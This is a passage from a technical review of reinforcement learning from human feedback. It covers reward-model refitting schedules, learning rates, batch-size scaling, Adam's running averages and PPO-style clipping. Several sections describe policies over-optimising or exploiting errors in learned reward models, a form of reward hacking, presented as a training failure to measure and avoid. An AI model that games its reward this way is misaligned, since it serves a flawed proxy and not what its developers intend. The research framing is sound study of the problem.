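Metcalf and colleagues' method, REED, also trains the reward model to predict a summary of the next state from the current state and action, using all the experience in the buffer. The reward is a simple function of the same internal features used for this prediction, so those features are learned from far more data than the comparisons alone provide.

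Metcalf and colleagues measured stability by computing the variance of each stored step's predicted reward across successive refits. REED's rewards varied less than PEBBLE's with few comparisons, but the two differed little from about 500 comparisons upwards.

They suggest that steadier rewards partly explain why REED trains better policies. This fits the results on small datasets. With 50 comparisons on the two-legged walker, one version of REED scored 0.66 and PEBBLE scored 0.21. But with 500 comparisons on the four-legged robot, REED scored 1.10 and PEBBLE 0.56, even though REED's rewards were no longer much steadier than PEBBLE's. A reward can also be stable across refits and still be wrong, so low variance is at best a partial sign of quality.

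Training a new policy on the frozen final reward helps separate the effect of a changing reward from the quality of the final one. On the four-legged robot, with more than 200 comparisons, new policies trained on a frozen REED reward did better than the policies trained while the reward was still being learned. On the two-legged walker, they usually did slightly worse. A changing reward can therefore hold a policy back, but the final reward may also suit the policy trained alongside it better than a new one.

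### Rewards that fail a new policy

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied that second danger in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They taught a simulated running robot, half cheetah, with 2,000 comparisons in 50 rounds of 40. The policy trained for about 20,000 steps per round in one setting and about 160,000 in another. They then froze each reward model and used it to train new policies from scratch.

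More training between rounds gave a better original policy but worse new ones. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that with long rounds, most of the comparisons showed a robot that already ran well, so the reward model learned to distinguish good runs from slightly better ones. It would have seen few clips of a robot going from stumbling to running, which is where a new policy must begin. The same decline did not appear in a small grid world.

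In another grid world, a single reward model sometimes gave very high scores to places that the original policy rarely visited. Some new policies went there and earned almost no true reward. With an average of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging had almost no effect on the original policy, so testing only that policy would not have revealed the benefit.

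### Refitting in language-model training

The same problems appear with language models, on a different timescale. Developers commonly train on fresh responses, so outdated rewards rarely last beyond a batch. But the value estimate and the optimiser's running averages carry over when the reward is refitted, and the averages take time to adjust to gradients of a new size.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting comparisons, refitting the reward and training a policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges, and the trained reward models and policy had at most 410 million parameters. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps.

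Fitting each new reward model to all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest round or a sample of constant size. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did not work as well at the smaller model size. Over-optimisation decreased in later rounds, but most methods gained little after the third.

The most reliable way to start each round was to go back to the model from before reinforcement learning and train it on the new reward. Policies that continued from the previous round could not recover once they had over-optimised, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, so a better reward model does not necessarily correct a policy that over-optimised an earlier one. Averaging the old and new weights improved results on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

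Refitting the reward model can help even without new comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to old comparisons whose responses resemble what the current policy writes. The weights are ratios of the responses' probabilities under the current policy to their probabilities under the original policy. Retraining the reward model this way after every few policy updates improved both summarisation and chatbot training. However, the ratios can become extreme. If each of 200 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times more likely. Reweighting also adds no information about kinds of responses that are missing from the data.

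Recent systems refit much more often. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several schedules on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using a larger reward model to simulate the human judge. One schedule collected all the comparisons before fitting the reward. Another retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting points after every 25,600 comparisons. The online schedule adjusted both after every 64 comparisons.

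The full online method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the result the one-off schedule achieved with 200,000. It also used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare, so the reduction isn't due to frequent refitting alone.

Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods improved for a while and then "tank". Lowering the learning rate delayed the drop, and returning to an earlier checkpoint avoided it, but both gave worse results than their remedy, which changes the policy update. The update multiplies each response's gradient by p − 1/2, where p is the estimated chance that it beats the other response to the same prompt. If p is 0.7 for the better response, the multipliers are +0.2 for that response and −0.2 for the worse one. The remedy adds a small positive constant to both. A constant of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, would make them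 +0.25 and −0.15. A plausible reason this helps is that pushing a sampled response down moves probability to text that nobody has sampled or judged, and the constant makes the downward pushes weaker than the upward ones.

This update also protects the policy from changes in the reward's scale, because p − 1/2 stays between −0.5 and 0.5 no matter how far apart a refit moves two rewards.

Other work also supports refitting on the policy's latest output. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) updates its reward model every few hundred steps on fresh responses graded by a stronger model, and reports that the exact interval mattered little within a reasonable range. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a policy to write critiques. In each iteration it updates the model that scores the critiques before it updates the policy,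 so the policy never trains on scores fitted to its older critiques.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) concentrates its checks on the proposals that the reward model rates most highly, where policy training is most likely to exploit an error. It carries out these proposals and adds the measured results to the reward model's context, without retraining it. A team working with comparisons instead of measured outcomes could likewise send its top-rated responses to the judges.

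### Choosing a schedule

Published schedules differ too much in their units to give one recommended interval, but they show what has worked or been tested.

| Work | Policy training between refits | New judgements per refit |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, locomotion | 20,000 time steps, about 20 episodes | 20 to 140 comparisons |
| McKinney and colleagues | About 20,000 to 160,000 time steps | 40 comparisons |
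| Wolf and colleagues | 6,000 PPO steps | Comparisons for 1,000 instructions |
| Asghari and colleagues, periodic | Full retraining | 25,600 comparisons |
| Asghari and colleagues, online | A small update | 64 comparisons |

It is better to time refits by the policy's behaviour than by a fixed schedule. Before each refit, a team can measure the current reward model's accuracy on the new batch of comparisons, which it has not yet trained on, and refit more often if accuracy has dropped sharply since the previous batch. With 100 comparisons and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is nearly 5 points, so a drop of a few points may be due to chance. Accuracy also falls when the policy's responses become more alike and the pairs harder to judge. Checking how often a second judge agrees on some of the same pairs helps to show whether the pairs are harder or the reward model is failing.

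Spreading the comparisons evenly over training is a reasonable default. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared an even schedule with schedules that started at twice or half as many comparisons per session, and found no large difference on most tasks.

**How many comparisons to add.** The size of the jump at a refit depends on how many comparisons the reward model already has. For two equally good styles of answer, the estimated gap again has a variance of about 4/n after n comparisons, so adding m more and refitting to all of them changes the gap by a random amount with variance

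4/n − 4/(n + m).

Going from 100 comparisons to 200 moves the gap by about 0.14 in log-odds units, while going from 1,000 to 1,100 moves it by only 0.02. If each refit uses only the latest 100 comparisons, the typical jump is 0.28 and never shrinks. Pooling all the comparisons therefore works like a rating step that gets smaller over time, which agrees with what Wolf and colleagues found.

Large jumps are thus most likely at the start, which makes it especially useful to collect a few hundred comparisons before training the policy. Later, small batches of comparisons do little harm to stability but may not be enough to correct a new fault. If the refitted model still scores the latest behaviour wrongly, the newest comparisons need more weight, or the judges need to compare more responses of that kind.

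Any stored reward that the policy will use again needs to be recomputed after each refit. For a small reward model in robotics, this takes little compute. For language models, it is usually simpler to finish the current batch under one version of the reward and discard that batch before switching to the next version. If the program uses a value estimate, training that estimate alone for a few batches after a large refit should reduce the false advantages described above, although none of these studies tested this.

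**When to freeze the reward.** A fixed reward gives the policy a steady target, and is reasonable as long as it stays accurate on the policy's own output. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a fixed judge model scored the answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 training steps. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, so the policy had not learned to exploit it. This was easy to check because the tasks had answer keys. When the reward is learned from comparisons, the equivalent is to keep sending a small random sample of current responses to the judges that supply the comparisons, and to resume refitting if the reward model starts to disagree with them.

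A new policy will start with the same poor behaviour that the early comparisons cover, so anyone who plans to reuse a finished reward model should keep those comparisons in its training data and train at least one new policy on it from scratch.

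## Choosing the policy's learning rate, schedule and optimiser averages

Even with a steady reward, the learning rate α has to suit the policy. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so a parameter whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about α per step, regardless of the gradient's size. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the average stays near zero and the parameter hardly moves.

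The best learning rate α depends on the batch size, the length of the run, which parameters the developer trains and how the reward reaches individual tokens. Most of the careful measurements come from training with verifiable rewards, and there is less evidence for learned rewards.

### Learning rates with a learned reward

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO against a 2-billion-parameter reward model, using Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. Their normal learning rate was 3×10⁻⁶. They also repeated the first 500 updates at 5×10⁻⁶, 8×10⁻⁶ and 1×10⁻⁵ to test larger steps.

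At each learning rate, the experiments compared several ways of dividing the reward within a response. Ordinary PPO uses one score for the whole response, which raises or lowers the probability of all its tokens together. Sentence-level credit deletes words from each sentence, rescores the response, and gives more of the reward to sentences where the deletions change the score more. Token-level credit uses a small network to weight each token. The full S2T method combines sentence-level and token-level credit and limits how far a token's weight can depart from the average.

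At a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵, the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are, stayed within bounds for every method but fluctuated much more than at the lower rates. Token-level credit had the largest fluctuations, more variable rewards than S2T, and the fastest growth in KL divergence from the reference policy. Ordinary PPO and sentence-level credit usually had the lowest KL divergence, and S2T was in between. Chen and colleagues report no collapse of ordinary PPO at any of these rates, but 500 updates is a short test for a method they normally train for 6,000.

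Uneven credit probably acts like a higher learning rate for a few tokens. Suppose a response of 200 tokens has an advantage of 1, and one token gets 10% of the credit. That is 20 times the average share of 0.5%, so this token's advantage becomes 20. If the reward model has misjudged the response, that token gets a very large push in the wrong direction.

Two earlier methods of assigning credit to individual tokens, ABC and SCAR, did much worse at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵. ABC divides the reward according to the reward model's attention, and SCAR estimates how much each token adds to the score. With both, the training reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run while the KL divergence kept growing. S2T avoided this, but the comparison shows only one illustrative run.

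Chen and colleagues ran three seeds only at the normal learning rate, and those results are less clear. During the first 1,000 steps, the average change in PPO's objective from one checkpoint to the next was 0.011 for ordinary PPO and 0.001 for S2T. The reported spreads, 0.034 and 0.013, were larger than the averages. Ordinary PPO had the least variable rewards of all four methods. S2T also took 82% longer per step.

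For ordinary PPO, 3×10⁻⁶ is therefore a reasonable starting learning rate, and 1×10⁻⁵ should be used cautiously. A developer who switches to token-level credit should test lower rates again, because the old rate produces larger changes in some tokens.

### A constant rate that failed late

The clearest example of a late collapse comes from training with verifiable rewards. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with batches of 64 responses and no KL penalty. They trained a small adapter (a set of added parameters) and froze the original weights. With a constant learning rate, one run improved until about step 200, then lost nearly all its reward by step 280.

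Kazakov and Javat avoided the collapse by using a learning-rate schedule. The rate rises to its peak over the first 10% of training (*warm-up*), then follows a cosine curve down to 15% of the peak. They used this schedule in all their main experiments, with a peak of 1×10⁻⁵ on the mathematics datasets.

They suggest that the constant rate failed because its steps stayed large late in training, when advantage estimates can become unstable. The timing of the decay makes this explanation less certain. Their runs on another dataset, DeepMath-Hard, lasted 674 steps, and in a run of that length the schedule would still be at 90% of its peak at step 200 and 77% at step 280. Unless the collapsed run was planned to be much shorter, the decay had barely started by then, and the warm-up may have mattered just as much. Warm-up with cosine decay is still a sensible default, but nobody here tested the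 two separately.

A learning rate that suits one adapter can also fail with another. LoRA, a common adapter, adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, and its *rank* is the width of those matrices. With the same peak rate and schedule, accuracy on DeepMath-Hard was 73% at rank 64 but 5% at rank 128. Kazakov and Javat attribute this to the structure of the updates. They did not try a lower learning rate for the high ranks, so step size may partly explain the failure.

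### Learning rate and batch size

Larger batches give less noisy gradients and so allow a higher learning rate α. The usual rule for Adam is to raise α in proportion to the square root of the batch size.

The rule follows from how Adam scales its steps. When noise makes up most of the gradient, averaging over b responses shrinks the gradient's typical size in proportion to 1/√b. Adam divides by that size, so the useful part of each step is proportional to α√b. Each step uses b responses, which makes the useful movement per response proportional to

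α√b / b = α/√b.

To keep this constant, α must be proportional to √b. If the batch size quadruples and the learning rate doubles, each step moves the policy four times as far in the useful direction, but the same number of responses provides a quarter as many steps.

*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule with one optimiser step per batch. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with GRPO on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. The base learning rate was 1×10⁻⁶ for a batch of 128 prompts with eight responses each. For batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts, the learning curves stayed within about one percentage point of each other when plotted against the number of responses. With 2,048 or 4,096 prompts, the model needed 60% more responses than the 128-prompt run to reach 77% accuracy.

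When the batch doubled from 128 to 256 prompts but the learning rate α stayed at 1×10⁻⁶, the model needed 67% more responses and 42% more time. With the square-root rule, increasing the batch to 1,024 prompts reduced training time from 11.9 hours to 8.4, because the same hardware generates responses more efficiently in large batches.

The rule also held for PPO with batches of 256 to 2,048 responses, but failed at 4,096. In these runs, the policy's gradient shrank as the batch grew, as the rule requires, but the value model's gradient hardly changed. The value model may therefore need its own learning rate and scaling. Li, Wang and colleagues set its learning rate to ten times the policy's and trained it alone for 30 steps before training the policy.

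#### Several steps per batch

*Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studied the more common case where the optimiser takes several steps on each batch. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on verifiable mathematics problems, using eight steps per batch and the square-root rule. The model learned more slowly with larger batches, and this slowdown grew with the learning rate.

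| Learning rate with 512 responses | Extra responses needed with a batch of 4,096 to reach 15% accuracy | Final accuracy with a batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 1×10⁻⁶ | 40% | 25% |
| 5×10⁻⁶ | 72% | 23% and 5% (two seeds) |
| 1×10⁻⁵ | 134% | 20% and 1% (two seeds) |

The square-root rule keeps the distance moved per response constant but doesn't guarantee equal progress. The best direction changes as the policy moves, and the direction can't be corrected partway through a long step. Under a simple model of this curvature, the progress lost grows with the square of the step length, so two steps of length 1 lose 1² + 1² = 2 units, while one step of length 2 loses 2² = 4.

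To find out when training fails, Li, Quan and colleagues removed PPO's clip from some runs. They counted a run as failed when its accuracy fell below half of its best value, or when its gradient stayed above four times its early size. At the highest of the three learning rates, a batch of 512 lasted 648 optimiser steps in one run, while a batch of 4,096 lasted only 56 to 80. Counted in responses, though, both failed after 30,000 to 50,000. A simple formula fits the results:

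responses before failure ≈ C · √b / α,

where b is the number of responses per optimiser step and C is about 0.044 for this model. With b = 64 and α = 1×10⁻⁵, the formula gives 35,000 responses. Of the 18 runs that failed, 14 did so within a factor of 1.5 of the prediction.

The formula assumes that a policy fails once it has drifted a certain distance in a consistent direction, so halving α should double the time to failure. If random noise caused the failures, halving α would quadruple it. The measured factor was about 1.6, with 2 near the edge of the uncertainty range. The data therefore favour steady drift over noise, even if they don't fit the formula exactly.

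A lower learning rate is therefore safe mainly because the run ends before the policy fails. At 1×10⁻⁶ with b = 64, the formula predicts failure at about 350,000 responses, and the experiment stopped at 98,000. PPO's clip delays failure further, so the formula's estimate is cautious for runs that use PPO.

#### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that the square-root rule works over a limited range of batch sizes, beyond which larger batches need more responses in total. Li, Wang and colleagues found that training needed few extra responses with batches of up to 8,192, while Li, Quan and colleagues put the turning point between about 2,000 and 9,000 and found that it was lower at higher learning rates. The number of steps per batch does not fully explain the difference. When Li, Quan and colleagues took one step per batch, training with batches of 4,096 still needed 20% to 45%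 more responses than training with batches of 512.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. With the larger model, the run with 512 responses per batch reached the accuracy target after 102,000 responses, and the run with 4,096 reached it after 123,000, 20% more. Li, Wang and colleagues treat these curves as aligned, and their checkpoints are too far apart to measure the difference precisely.

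Their learning rate was also lower relative to the batch, with α/√b at 3×10⁻⁸, compared with 12×10⁻⁸ to 125×10⁻⁸ in the eight-step runs of *Two Clocks*. Under the curvature argument, a higher ratio should lead to an earlier turning point, so both results could be right. But the models differ in size by a factor of 20, and neither study used a reward learned from comparisons.

Li, Quan and colleagues also tried to get some of the benefits of both small and large batches by training with 512 responses per batch for the first 25,000 responses, then switching to 4,096 or 8,192. They reset Adam and repeated the warm-up at the switch. Final accuracy was close to that of the best fixed batch size, although three quarters of the responses were in large batches. Switching anywhere between 25,000 and 74,000 responses worked about equally well.

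### One very large step

A brief jump in the learning rate can also make a policy fail. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, trained the half-cheetah robot with several algorithms, using rewards from the simulator. They briefly raised the learning rate once in each run, between 20% and 40% of the way through training. PPO, soft actor-critic and TD3 had performed about equally well before the jump, but PPO's performance then collapsed and never recovered, while the other two, both off-policy algorithms, kept learning.

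The replay buffer seems to explain the result better than controlled randomness does. After a bad step, soft actor-critic and TD3 can still learn from experience they stored while the policy was good, whereas PPO can learn only from what the damaged policy does next. Zhang and colleagues argue that controlled randomness, such as soft actor-critic's reward for varied actions, protects training. This cannot fully explain the result, because TD3 has no such reward and its policy is deterministic apart from exploration noise.

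PPO for language models also discards its old batches, so it probably shares this weakness, although a KL penalty pulls the policy back towards a working reference. One robot task is weak evidence of how large a spike a language model can tolerate, but it does show that a run's average learning rate isn't enough to judge whether the run is safe. Both Adam itself and mistakes when restarting from a checkpoint can cause a spike.

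### Adam's two averages

For each parameter with gradient g, Adam keeps two running averages:

m ← β1 · m + (1 − β1) · g

v ← β2 · v + (1 − β2) · g²

It then moves the parameter by α · m̂/√v̂, where m̂ is m/(1 − β1^t), v̂ is v/(1 − β2^t), and t counts the steps since training began. The divisions by 1 − β1^t and 1 − β2^t correct for both averages starting at zero. With the usual constants, β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, m covers roughly the last 10 gradients and v roughly the last 1,000.

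Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, analysed what happens when the gradient suddenly grows. Suppose a parameter has had almost no gradient for many thousands of steps, and then its gradient becomes 1 and stays there. After n more steps, m is 1 − 0.9ⁿ and v is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The corrections no longer have any effect because t is large. The parameter therefore moves by

α · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / √(1 − 0.999ⁿ).

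| Steps since the gradient appeared | m | √v | Movement, in multiples of α | Movement if β1 = β2 = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 5.8 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 6.6 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 3.2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 1.00 |

After a large jump in the gradient, Adam's running average of the gradient catches up within a few dozen steps, but its running average of the squared gradient takes thousands. In the meantime, Adam divides by a number that is too small, so over the first 100 steps the parameter moves about 470α instead of 100α, where α is the learning rate. Smaller jumps have less effect. The largest single step is 5.2α if the gradient grows tenfold and 1.9α if it doubles.

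Preference training can cause sudden jumps in gradient size. If refitting the reward changes its scale, the value estimate's gradient changes too, and GRPO can get almost no gradient from hard prompts until some responses succeed.

#### Equal constants

If β1 and β2 are equal, both averages give the same weight to each past gradient. The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares, so m̂² cannot exceed v̂, and no parameter can move by more than α in one step.

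According to Ellis and colleagues, Dohare and colleagues proposed equal constants to help avoid performance collapse. Ellis and colleagues tested the idea with PPO on Craftax, a survival game that supplies its own reward. Over eight seeds, equal constants performed about as well as the usual ones, with no significant difference.

Setting Adam's two averaging constants equal limits the size of each step but not the total distance moved over many steps. Setting both to 0.9 also makes the estimate of gradient size noisier, because it is based on only about ten recent gradients. Equal constants are easy to try when Adam's steps are clearly too large, but they cannot prevent every kind of collapse.

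#### Resetting the step count

Ellis and colleagues prefer to keep both averages and reset only the step count t whenever the training target changes. In PPO, this happens with every new batch. Their method, Adam-Rel, brings back the corrections that Adam uses at the start of training, and multiplies each step by

√(1 − 0.999ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9ⁿ),

where n now counts steps since the reset. In the example above, this exactly cancels the excess and the parameter moves by α each time.

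The same factor shrinks the steps even when the gradient has not jumped. The first step after a reset is then 0.32 times its normal size, and the twelfth is 0.15 times. If PPO takes 16 steps per batch, the average is about 0.18, so Adam-Rel also lowers the effective learning rate by a factor of more than five, and anyone who adopts it needs to tune α again.

Smaller steps alone do not seem to explain Adam-Rel's success. Ellis and colleagues trained DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, on ten Atari games and tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser. Adam-Rel reached 66% of human performance, while ordinary Adam reached 29%. Adam-Rel also did better than ordinary Adam with PPO on Craftax.

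Resetting the averages along with the step count worked badly. It reached 24% on the Atari games and did far worse than the other methods on Craftax, where a reset came with every batch. Immediately after a full reset, m̂/√v̂ is 1 or −1, so every parameter moves by the full α in a direction set by one noisy gradient. The reset in *Two Clocks* caused no such trouble, probably because it happened only once and came with a warm-up.

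None of these experiments used a learned reward. Resetting the step count after a large refit is reasonable to test, but a full reset after every batch is hard to justify.

### A tuning procedure

Published learning rates give a starting range for policy-gradient training. DPO needs its own.

| Work | Reward | Responses per optimiser step | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Learned | 2 | 3×10⁻⁶ | Trained for 6,000 steps |
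| Li, Wang and colleagues | Verifiable | 1,024 | 1×10⁻⁶ | Reached the target accuracy |
| Li, Quan and colleagues | Verifiable | 64 | 1×10⁻⁶ | No failure in 98,000 responses |
| Li, Quan and colleagues | Verifiable | 64 | 5×10⁻⁶ | One of two runs lost most of its accuracy |
| Kazakov and Javat | Verifiable | 64 | Peak of 1×10⁻⁵ | Worked with warm-up and decay, collapsed in a run at a constant rate |

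It makes sense to fix the batch size and the number of steps per batch before sweeping the learning rate, because the safe rate depends on both. A first sweep can try 1×10⁻⁶, 3×10⁻⁶ and 1×10⁻⁵, with warm-up and cosine decay in every run. If the best rate is at either end, the sweep should extend in that direction. A second sweep can try half and double the best rate. If the batch size later grows fourfold, the new starting point is twice the old rate, and a short comparison at equal numbers of responses will show whether this scaling still holds.

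Adam's β₁ and β₂ can start at their usual values. The program should record the largest values of m̂/√v̂ during training. If they often rise well above 1 and performance drops soon afterwards, it is worth testing β₁ = β₂ or resetting Adam's step count.

One seed per learning rate is enough to discard rates that fail immediately. The two or three best candidates need at least three seeds each, because results can vary widely between seeds. Kazakov and Javat trained all the parameters of their Qwen model with three seeds and reached accuracies of 77.3%, 77.7% and 64.5%. With an adapter called DoRA, the same seeds gave 84.0%, 76.6% and 62.5%. Both methods did worst with the third seed, so comparing them seed by seed removes some of the noise. The differences between the methods on each seed have a standard deviation of about 5 points, compared with about 13 if the two sets of results had been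 independent.

Three seeds are too few to rule out occasional collapse. If a learning rate makes one run in five collapse, three runs will all succeed 51% of the time. It takes 14 runs to bring the chance that all of them succeed below 5%. Few teams can train a large model that many times, so it is safer to choose a rate between a third and a half of the highest one that worked.

Short runs can rule out bad learning rates but cannot show that a rate is safe. Kazakov and Javat's constant-rate run would have looked excellent in a 200-step sweep. The final candidates should therefore run for as long as the real training will. Shorter runs should use the cosine schedule for the full planned run and stop early. Compressing the schedule to fit a short run makes the learning rate fall much sooner, so the candidate looks safer than it would be in the full run.

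A stress test at a higher learning rate can save time. If a run at four times the planned rate fails after 20,000 responses, the formula from *Two Clocks* predicts failure after 80,000 at the planned rate, while the weaker dependence on learning rate in the measured results suggests about 50,000. The lower figure is the safer guide, but it still needs some margin because two seeds with identical settings failed after 42,000 and 74,000 responses. This method comes from work with verifiable rewards. With a learned reward, over-optimisation can ruin the policy earlier, even if the optimiser is stable.

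When the learning rate is too low, performance rises slowly but steadily and is still rising when training ends, while the KL divergence stays small. Kazakov and Javat saw this when they raised the batch size to 256 without raising the learning rate. A rank-8 LoRA adapter trained for only 168 steps and reached 20% training accuracy, which was still improving. With the smaller batch, 674 steps had given a test accuracy of 78%.

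When the learning rate is too high, the KL divergence grows quickly while performance stalls or falls, and different seeds give very different results. With a learned reward, a separate judge should measure performance.

A flat curve near zero can mean that the steps are too small or too large. In the same large-batch experiment, LoRA adapters of rank 64 and above never got past about 6%, and we can't tell from the curve alone which problem they had. The simplest test is to restart training twice, once with a learning rate three times lower and once with a rate three times higher. If a run has made progress and then stalled, a developer can branch from a recent checkpoint, keep Adam's averages, and continue at half and at double the current rate. The original rate was too low if the faster branch improves more per response and its KL divergence grows only moderately, and too high if the slower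 branch does better.

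## Limiting how far one update can move the policy

The learning rate controls how far the parameters move, but the same movement can barely change one answer and greatly change another. PPO and similar methods therefore also limit changes in the policy's probabilities. For a language model, they usually apply the limit to each *token*, the word or piece of a word that the model adds at each step.

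### What the clip does

For each token, PPO's objective takes the smaller of ρ · Adv and clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · Adv, where ρ is the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at generation. With c = 0.2, the effect of a token's gradient depends on its advantage and on how far its probability has already moved:

| | ρ below 0.8 | ρ from 0.8 to 1.2 | ρ above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
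| Positive advantage | Pushes the token up | Pushes the token up | No push |
| Negative advantage | No push | Pushes the token down | Pushes the token down |

For a token with an advantage of −1, the unclipped term at ρ = 0.7 is −0.7 and the clipped term is −0.8. The minimum is −0.8, a constant, so the gradient is zero and training stops pushing the token's probability down. At ρ = 1.5 the terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is now the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the token's probability back down.

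Clipping removes a token's own gradient, but the token's probability can still change. Gradients from other tokens change the same parameters, and Adam's running average of past gradients keeps moving them in the old direction for several steps. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Importance Sampling*, measured the resulting drift on four simulated robots, using ten passes over each batch. PPO's KL divergence from the policy that generated the batch exceeded 0.04 in 44% to 84% of iterations, depending on the robot, and peaked at 11.6.

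TRPO, PPO's predecessor, enforces a real bound on each update. It maximises the average of ρ · Adv while keeping the KL divergence from the old policy below a fixed value. The permitted area is called a *trust region* because, within it, the old policy's data are still a fair guide to an update's effect. In the same tests, TRPO's divergence never exceeded its bound of 0.01. However, TRPO scored lower than PPO on all four robots, probably because it takes only one policy step per batch.

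Schulman and colleagues also tried a softer alternative to clipping, a penalty on the KL divergence from the old policy. After each batch, they doubled the penalty's weight if the divergence was more than 1.5 times its target, and halved it if the divergence was less than the target divided by 1.5. The best version scored 0.74 on their robot tasks. Clipping scored higher with c = 0.1 (0.76) and c = 0.2 (0.82), but lower with c = 0.3 (0.70).

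### Equal ratios, unequal shifts

At c = 0.2, training stops pushing up a token with probability 0.01 once it passes 0.012, and stops pushing down a token with probability 0.9 once it falls below 0.72. The ratio changes by 20% in both cases, but the first token gains only 0.002 of probability while the second loses 0.18. Even if every batch raised the rare token exactly to its limit, its probability would take 22 batches to reach 0.5.

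The clip doesn't limit how far a token's probability can rise if it starts above 0.83, because 1.2 times that probability is more than 1. It therefore can't slow a policy's final approach to certainty, which the committal rate measures.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a limit should depend on how much probability has moved. *Total variation* measures this as half the sum of the absolute changes in all the tokens' probabilities, which equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy. PPO's clip uses |ρ − 1| for a single drawn token, which is a very noisy estimate of that average.

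DPPO blocks an update to a token's probability if the update would move it further from its old value and the shift D already exceeds a threshold δ. In the simplest version, D is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. Another version uses the KL divergence between the old and new distributions over two outcomes, the sampled token and any other token. Tracking the 20 most likely tokens as well brought no significant gain.

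| Limit | A rewarded token at 0.01 can rise to | A penalised token at 0.9 can fall to |
|---|---|---|
| PPO clip, c = 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.72 |
| Absolute change, δ = 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Absolute change, δ = 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Two-way KL, δ = 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.78 |

These values follow from the formulas, and like PPO's clip they mark where the push stops, not where the probability must stay.

Qi and colleagues say that PPO restrains rare tokens too much and likely tokens too little. Their results support the first claim better than the second. In four of their five large experiments on mathematics, the absolute-change version of DPPO limited changes in probability to δ = 0.2. This limit is never stricter than a clip of 0.2, because 20% of a probability can't exceed 0.2. Their clipped GRPO baseline allowed rises of 27%, but that makes little difference to the comparison. DPPO still learned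 faster and more steadily than the baseline, so most of the gain must come from loosening the limit on rare tokens.

A separate test supports the same conclusion. Removing the clip only for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made a 1.7-billion-parameter model learn considerably faster. Most of the tokens that PPO clipped had probabilities below 0.15. They included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which often begin a new step of reasoning.

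Trust-region theory gives little help in choosing the size of the limit. Qi and colleagues prove that an update can fall short of its predicted improvement by at most 4ξ times the total variation summed over a response's tokens, where ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. Since the average reward can never fall by more than 2ξ, this bound is nearly useless once the sum reaches about 0.5. For a response of 1,000 tokens, that is an average shift of 0.0005 per token. Single-token thresholds such as 0.15 or 0.2 were therefore chosen because they worked in experiments rather than derived from the theorem.

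### Asymmetric and sequence-level clips

A simpler way to help rare tokens is to raise only the upper limit. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, allows ratios from 0.8 to 1.28. A token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 in one batch and, at that rate, needs 16 batches to reach 0.5, so the higher limit helps only modestly.

Qi and colleagues tested removing the upper and lower limits, separately and together, for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit kept the policy's choices varied but barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but the policy later lost variety and its reward dropped. Removing both made learning fast and stable.

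*Sequence-level* clipping applies one limit to the whole response. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, then limits the geometric mean of these ratios to a narrow range, for example from 0.9997 to 1.0004. Because the token ratios multiply, this range lets a 1,000-token response become up to 26% less likely or 49% more likely.

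*Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on a 30-billion-parameter *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Most systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same token even with identical parameters. The paper tracked this mismatch, which is a common warning sign. The mismatch grew fastest with an upper limit of 1.2, grew more slowly with 1.24 and 1.28, and showed no such growth with sequence-level clipping.

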